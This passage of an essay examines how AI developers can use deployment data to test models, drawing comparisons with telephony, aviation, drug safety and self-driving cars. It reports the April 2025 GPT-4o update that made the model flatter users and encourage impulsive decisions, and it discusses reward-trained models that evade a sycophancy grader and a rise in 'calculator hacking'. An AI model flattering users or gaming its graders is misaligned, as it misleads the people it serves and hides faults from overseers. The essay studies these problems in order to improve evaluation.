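The formula in the last column passes 100% at the eleventh update, so some other limit, such as the number of spreadsheets users have, would have to stop the growth before then. A replay uses the share from the previous row, so it lags behind actual use. Starting from 5% with a coefficient of 0.6, the replay is 3 points behind after the first update and 1.8 after the second, and the gap keeps shrinking toward zero. With a coefficient of 1.1, the gap widens with every update.

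Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result under three conditions. The loss must curve upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a fixed amount γ (strong convexity). Its slope must change by at most β times any change in the model or the data (smoothness). And when the model changes by some distance, the data may shift by at most ε times that distance. Repeated updating then reaches a single stable point if

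ε < γ / β

In the spreadsheet example, the loss could be the squared difference between attention and use. Then γ and β are both 2, the limit is 1, and ε is the coefficient 0.6.

If any one of these conditions is missing, updating may never settle. In one of the researchers' examples, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts 0.5 or more and 1 when it predicts less, so the updated predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A route planner could behave this way if it sent every driver to whichever road was empty yesterday. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later research, gives the same three conditions for guaranteed convergence.

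A stable point also need not be a good one. Perdomo and colleagues consider a coin whose bias increases with the strength of the prediction. With a natural bias of 0.1 and an effect of 0.2, repeated updating settles at a prediction strength of 0.125, but error is lowest at 0.167, because a stronger prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. A system that minimised its own error would therefore push the coin further from its natural bias than repeated updating does. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and best points are close together if the loss meets certain conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases that don't meet those conditions, in which a stable point is arbitrarily worse than the best one.

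The theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to chatbots, because the loss of a large neural network isn't convex and nobody has measured ε for ChatGPT's users. But the feedback still exists. GPT-5 launched with a router, software that chooses which model answers each message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included users manually switching models. People who learned that writing "think hard" got them a slower model would have changed the router's training data.

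A developer could use an A/B test to estimate how a single release changes users' conversations, by replaying the candidate model on conversation prefixes from both groups. The groups differ only in which model they used, so a difference in the candidate's failure rates between them would reflect that model's effect on the conversations rather than seasonal changes in use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

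OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which made the model more likely to write the kind of replies users had rated well. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

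Tests before the release gave conflicting results. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to confirm this. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

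OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. It released the update because the signals from trial users were positive, and later called this "the wrong call." The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises reporting by *The New York Times*, describes a team that found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It adds that managers preferred the version because users in the A/B test came back more often.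 In both accounts, user metrics outweighed the experts' judgement.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including problems with deception and personality, as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users willing to give direct feedback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

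Simulating longer conversations probably wasn't necessary to catch this fault. Flattery is visible in a single reply, so OpenAI could have found the increase by replaying ordinary conversations with a grader for flattery, or an audit that recognised it as a problem. Longer tests would have been more useful for finding out how months of agreement affect a person.

### One signal for training and testing

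Developers use deployment data both to measure a model and to train it. A measurement is useful if it can reveal that training went wrong, but this is difficult when the measurement relies on the same signal as the training.

Suppose users describe a mistaken plan, and give a thumbs-up to 4% of replies that correct them and 10% of replies that agree:

| | Replies that correct the user | Replies that agree | Thumbs-up rate |
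|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 30% | 5.8% |
| New model, trained on ratings | 40% | 60% | 7.6% |

Ratings rise by almost a third while bad replies double. An A/B test that compares ratings will favour the new model, because it was trained to get higher ratings. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as one of the rewards in training and as one of the measures in A/B tests, so the trial users' approval was weak evidence that the training had worked as intended. Testing on users who hadn't supplied training data wouldn't have helped, since they probably like agreement just as much.

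The same problem can arise with graders. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the sycophancy of replies to conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward in training. If a developer then tests the model with the same grader, a low score may mean that the model flatters less, or that it now flatters in ways the grader doesn't recognise. For example, a model might stop calling users' ideas brilliant but still endorse a plan to quit a job and spend the savings on lottery tickets. The same grader would also miss this flattery in live traffic, so the forecast and the measured live rate would agree even though both were too low.

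A developer can guard against this by keeping a second grader, or a team of human readers, whose labels are never used in training. If the model's failure rate after training falls by 70% as measured by the grader used in training, but by only 20% as measured by the second, most of the apparent improvement is specific to the grader used in training.

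## How makers of other products use field data in testing

Engineers, airlines and drug regulators were using field data long before chatbots existed. They have had decades to learn where such data can mislead, and statisticians have worked out how much trouble-free use can prove about a new product.

### Testing in proportion to use

Representative sampling has a forerunner in telephone engineering. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993), John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described the operational profile, a list of the things a system does with the probability of each. Slides by Musa (1999) give part of an example profile for a telephone service, in which answered voice calls make up 18% of operations, unanswered voice calls 17%, and faxes 15%. A tester with time for 1,000 tests would run 180, 170 and 150 tests of these operations, respectively. If testing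 has to stop early, the most used functions will have had the most testing.

The profile also turns test results into a failure rate. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of input *x*, and let *O*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of failure on the next use is

sum of *O*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) over all inputs *x*

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Xingyu Zhao, 2026) argues that this reasoning still holds for language models, although the modelling is much harder. A model's replies are partly random, so *O*(*x*) becomes the probability of a failure. Engineers can list the limited number of operations a telephone service performs, but nobody can list what people type into a chatbot. A uniform sample of recent prefixes estimates the same sum without a list.

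Operational profiles show why a count of faults is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing 100 of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A test set of past failures that weights every case equally has the same weakness.

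### Crash reports, copied traffic and staged releases

When a Windows program crashes, the computer can send Microsoft a report. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes ten years of this service, Windows Error Reporting, which by then covered about a billion computers. Most reports contain only a label identifying the program, its version and the place in the code where it crashed. Microsoft's servers group reports that probably have the same cause and count them. If engineers need more detail, the service requests a snapshot of memory the next time the fault occurs. The computer sends nothing without permission from the user or an administrator, and about 90% of reports contain no user data. More than 700 other companies use the service to find faults in their own programs.

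Microsoft also used the reports to decide when a product was ready. It gave early versions to employees and volunteers, and each team had to reduce the number of crash reports significantly before release. Windows Vista programmers fixed over 5,000 bugs that reports from test versions had revealed. They had already fixed more than 100,000 using automated code analysis, so the reports exposed faults that the analysis had missed.

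The volunteers in one Windows trial weren't typical users. Nearly 5% of crash reports during the trial came from computers whose owners had pushed the processor beyond its rated speed. After the release, that share fell to around 1%. The first people to try a new chatbot feature may be just as unusual.

A crash-reporting system would not have recorded Daniel's false Sunday hours, because nothing crashed. Companies that run online services copy live requests to a new version to catch wrong answers as well as crashes, while users see only the old version's answers. Engineers call this shadow testing. Diffy, a tool that Twitter made public in 2015, sent each request to the new version and to two copies of the old one. The two old copies sometimes gave different answers, for instance because an answer contained the time, and Diffy discounted such differences when comparing the new version with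 the old.

OpenAI now replays the same conversations with both the old and new models, which removes shared errors in a similar way. But two replies from one model rarely match word for word, so the developer has to compare failure rates instead of individual answers.

Most software companies release a new version in stages, to perhaps 1% of users first, and watch for trouble. Microsoft monitored the volume of crash reports around major releases to find new errors quickly, according to a later edition of *Debugging in the (Very) Large*. The security company CrowdStrike did not stage one kind of update. In July 2024 it sent a faulty file of that kind to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. It has since promised to stage such updates.

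### Flight recordings and confidential reports

Airliners record hundreds of measurements during each flight, including speed, altitude and the positions of the controls. Airline analysts search the recordings for events such as hard landings or approaches that were too fast, even when the flight ended safely. In the United States, airlines also contribute de-identified data to a shared programme for finding hazards across the industry. Pilots' agreements usually restrict how airlines can use the recordings to discipline them.

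The results affect how pilots are tested at least as much as how aircraft are tested. In evidence-based training, airlines use flight data and incident reports to choose scenarios for pilots' regular simulator sessions. If the flight data show many unstable approaches at one airport, the next session can include the approach to that airport.

Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics to learn what instruments don't record, such as why a tired crew misheard an instruction. It does this on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. NASA removes the names and alerts the FAA and manufacturers to hazards. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. People report their own mistakes to NASA partly because NASA can't punish them.

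### Side effects and planned changes to medical software

A medicine reaches the market after trials with a few thousand people at most. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients has a certain reaction, the rule of three excludes only rates above about 1 in 1,000. To find rarer reactions, regulators rely on reports made after the medicine goes on sale. In the United States, doctors, patients and manufacturers send reports of suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

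Reports of drug reactions sent to the FDA have the same faults as user complaints about a chatbot. The FDA doesn't learn from them how many people took the drug without harm, and most reactions go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of reactions were missing from the reports.

The FDA therefore also looks for side effects itself, a practice called active surveillance. In its Sentinel system, insurers and hospital networks keep their patient records, run the FDA's queries on them, and return mostly summary results. Because the records include people who took a drug without side effects, the FDA can calculate how often a side effect occurs.

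One failure in the field led to a standard test for later drugs. Terfenadine, an allergy medicine, was safe for most people but could cause dangerous heart rhythms in those who also took certain antibiotics or antifungal drugs. It left the US market in 1998. Under international guidelines from 2005, companies were expected to test most new drugs for effects on heart rhythm before approval. This resembles turning an AI system's bad reply into a permanent test, except that regulators imposed the drug test on the whole industry.

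A company that makes a medical device containing AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays and wants to retrain it on images from newer scanners. The plan would specify the test images and the minimum accuracy in advance. The company could not release a retrained version under the plan if its accuracy fell below that minimum.

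### Recorded drives and road users who react

Companies that develop automated cars log what the sensors detected and what the software did. They keep most of these logs private, although US regulators have required reports of certain crashes since 2021. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how such a log could support an assessment of a safety monitor, which decides whether to intervene or let the car continue. Each entry needs to include the software version, the inputs, the driving conditions and the decision.

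The log also has to record the kind of failure. A monitor that brakes for no reason and one that misses a pedestrian have both failed, but they are dangerous in different ways. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log counts failures without their type, an assessor can dangerously overestimate the software's reliability, even when trying to allow for the missing detail. An AI developer who records only that a reply was bad, and not what was wrong with it, would have a similar problem.

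Engineers can run new driving software on a recorded drive much as OpenAI runs a new model on a recorded conversation. If the software only identifies objects, the replay can be very accurate, since identifying a cyclist doesn't change where the cyclist goes. The replay fails once the new software drives differently from the recorded car, because the recorded traffic can't react. If the recorded car kept going at a junction and the new software brakes, the van behind carries on as recorded and the test reports a crash, though a real driver would probably have slowed down.

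Conversely, if the monitor braked during the original drive and nothing went wrong, the recording doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Schwall and colleagues, who reconstructed what automated cars on public roads would probably have done if a human hadn't intervened, and modelled how other road users might have responded.

For longer tests, developers replace the recorded road users with reactive ones. Some follow a simple rule, such as keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, and others learn from recordings. Researchers then compare the simulated road users' speeds, gaps and collisions with those of real ones. Simulating road users is the closest parallel to the problem that limits OpenAI's replay to one reply. It's easier in one respect, because a van can only brake, accelerate or turn within physical limits, while a chatbot user can reply with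 anything. Simulated chatbot users have so far been too polite and too forgiving.

### How much trouble-free use can prove

The best-known requirement for critical systems in airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked whether testing could show that software was this reliable.

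Suppose a program fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *t*₀ hours without failing is *e*^(−λ*t*₀). An observer who started out treating every rate as equally plausible would now weight each rate by that chance. Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over these weights gives

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one-half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without trouble has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and only a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. To predict an even chance of a billion more hours, an observer must first see a billion trouble-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years on one computer or 114 years on 1,000 computers running at once.

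If an observer starts with a more favourable opinion, most of the confidence comes from that opinion instead of the test. A company's record provides limited assurance. If a method of writing software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes in a row, the eleventh product still has about an 8% chance of falling short. Aviation regulators knew of no trustworthy way to measure software faults, so they did not apply the numerical limit to them and instead examined how developers had written and checked the code.

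Road deaths present the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the cars have no fatal crash, the distance *n* needed for 95% confidence satisfies (1 − 0.0000000109)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

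A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year and would need about 12.5 years.

That assumes a perfect record. To estimate a rate to within 20%, a tester needs about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. Dividing 96 by the death rate gives 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Showing that the cars are better takes longer still. If their true rate is 0.872 per 100 million miles, 20% below the human rate, a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement needs

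0.872 × 10⁻⁸ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 0.872 × 10⁻⁸)]² ≈ 11.3 billion miles

Common failures need far less driving:

| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show with no failures that the rate is at most the human rate | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
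| Show that the rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves. In 2025, Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project, announced that its cars had passed 100 million miles without a human driver. The cars drove nearly all of those miles after Waymo began carrying passengers, as Kalra and Paddock would have expected. They had concluded that some uncertainty would remain at release, and recommended pilot schemes and rules that regulators could revise as evidence arrived.

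A large chatbot service accumulates usage data much faster. ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025. If someone checked every reply from one week and found no instance of a particular failure, the rule of three would imply that it occurs less than once in 6 billion messages. But the developer would get this evidence only after the release, and might replace the model a few months later.

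### When the product changes

Evidence from one version of a product applies to another only to the extent that the two behave alike, so an old record can lose its value quickly. Suppose a program has run 100 million times without a certain failure. Its developer then changes it, and believes there is a 10% chance that the change introduced a fault that causes the failure once in 10,000 runs. By that estimate, the chance of failure on the next run is at least 0.1 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000, and another billion trouble-free runs of the old version wouldn't lower it.

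Testing the new version can lower the probability that it has the fault. If the fault were present, 30,000 runs would show no failure only about 5% of the time. After 30,000 runs without a failure, the probability of the fault falls from 10% to about 0.55%, and the chance of failure on the next run falls to about 1 in 1.8 million.

Repairs are changes too, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Some large programs, they add, reach a stage where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good. Glerum and colleagues found that Windows crashes from most kinds of driver (software that connects Windows to devices and other low-level services) declined each year from 2004 to 2006. Antivirus software was one of two exceptions, and they attribute its crashes not declining to constant rewriting.

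Automated cars also change while their makers collect the evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) analyses 51 months of records of human drivers taking over from Waymo's test cars. Because Waymo updated the software during that period, the paper uses models designed for software whose reliability changes with revisions. Salako and Muhammad describe later methods that carry evidence from an old version to a new one, but these require assuming that the change was an improvement, which is often what a chatbot test is meant to establish.

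Engineers can keep field data from earlier versions of a product valid by changing one part at a time and keeping the parts separate. Retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour on any input, so a developer can't assume most of the model is unchanged and test only the rest. The earlier data is still useful for planning, since GPT-5.2's failure rates in deployment predicted GPT-5.4's about as well as the replay did. But calculator hacking more than tripled between those two models, and a developer can't support a claim about rare and serious harm by assuming that such jumps won't happen.

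### What is different about AI

Makers of other products collect field data because the reliability of their products depends on how people use them. People sometimes argue that these methods don't suit AI because a model's behaviour depends on what users type, but this dependence doesn't set AI apart. Suppose Musa's telephone service drops 2% of faxes and never fails otherwise. A customer who uses it for faxes 15% of the time has 300 failures per 100,000 operations, while one who does so 1% of the time has 20. Terfenadine was dangerous mainly when taken with other drugs, and a car that is safe in Arizona may not be safe on ice. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another.

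The range of inputs is a more serious difference. A tester can group drives by speed, weather and type of road, and expect similar drives to go similarly. Similar conversations are less likely to go similarly, because a small difference in wording can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Ordinary software can also fail on an unusual combination of inputs, but most programs accept a much narrower range.

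AI developers also lack a complete specification of a correct reply. A factory safety system either shuts the machine down when it should or doesn't, but Zhao notes that an acceptable tone for an email depends partly on the user, and that human and machine judges both make mistakes. Many drug trials handle similar judgments by having a committee that doesn't know which treatment a patient received decide whether an event such as a heart attack occurred. AI developers can similarly hide the model's name from graders, but no committee could read 200,000 replies.

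AI models are replaced much faster than medicines or aircraft. The active ingredient in an ibuprofen tablet is the same as it was forty years ago, so the evidence about it keeps growing. OpenAI released four main ChatGPT models in about seven months, and each one made the previous model's record less relevant. Online software changes even more often, sometimes daily, but engineers usually change only a small part of the code at a time.

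A fault in a model is present wherever that model runs. The same is true of faults in ordinary software, such as CrowdStrike's faulty update, and in a drug's active ingredient. This rules out using a duplicate as a backup, which works well with mechanical parts. If two pumps each fail independently once in 1,000 uses, both fail together once in a million. Two copies of the same faulty program fail on the same input, so the second adds no protection against that fault. Littlewood and Strigini report that even programs written by separate teams often fail together, because some inputs are hard for every team to handle. Using one language model to check another probably has a similar weakness, especially if both come from the same developer.

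Finally, users adapt to a model, and some attack it. Makers of other products face both problems. Drivers pay less attention when a car steers itself, bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and makers of security software routinely deal with attackers. Zhao treats security separately from reliability because attackers act deliberately. A random sample of past messages shows how often ordinary users will encounter a failure, but an attacker searches for a wording that works and may then share it with thousands of people.

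Each of these differences also occurs outside AI, but a chatbot developer is unusual in facing all of them at once and having only weeks to test each model.

### What AI developers can borrow

AI developers can adopt several of these practices with little change. Replay already tests models in proportion to use, and a developer can release a model to a small share of users first, as software companies do. Microsoft's practice of collecting a label before asking for details would also suit a chatbot. The service could grade replies as it writes them, store only the number of failures in each category, and ask a few users for permission to read their conversations when a new problem appears. This would protect people who never agreed to let staff read their messages, although replay would still need stored text from other users.

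Engineers are also reluctant to rely on a single safeguard. British guidelines for nuclear plants told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. Designers who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate protection. An AI developer could similarly limit how much it relies on a clean test result, and require filters, access limits or human approval for actions that could do great harm.

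The FDA's change plans would need more adaptation. A developer could agree in advance on the failure categories, the replay method and the highest acceptable rates, and then release any model that passed. OpenAI's registered forecasts contain some of these elements. But the FDA approves specific changes to a device with a defined medical purpose, while a new chatbot model may gain abilities that no model had when the plan was written. A plan based on the original GPT-5.4 replay would also have passed that model on calculator hacking, which the replay predicted would become rarer. Such a plan would have to allow for forecast error and require the developer to withdraw or repair a model whose failure rates in use exceeded the limit.

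In reactive simulation, the simulated users also need to object and give up about as often as people do. Until they do, long simulated conversations are better for finding failures than for estimating how common those failures are.

The practices with no real counterpart in AI are mostly institutional. No neutral organisation collects confidential reports of ordinary failures and near misses from staff at competing AI companies, as NASA does for aviation. No regulator can query several developers' logs and get comparable failure rates, as the FDA can with medical records through its Sentinel system. Under the EU's monitoring rules, the provider keeps the data. An AI version of Sentinel would require competing companies to agree on what counts as a failure and run the same graders on their own traffic.
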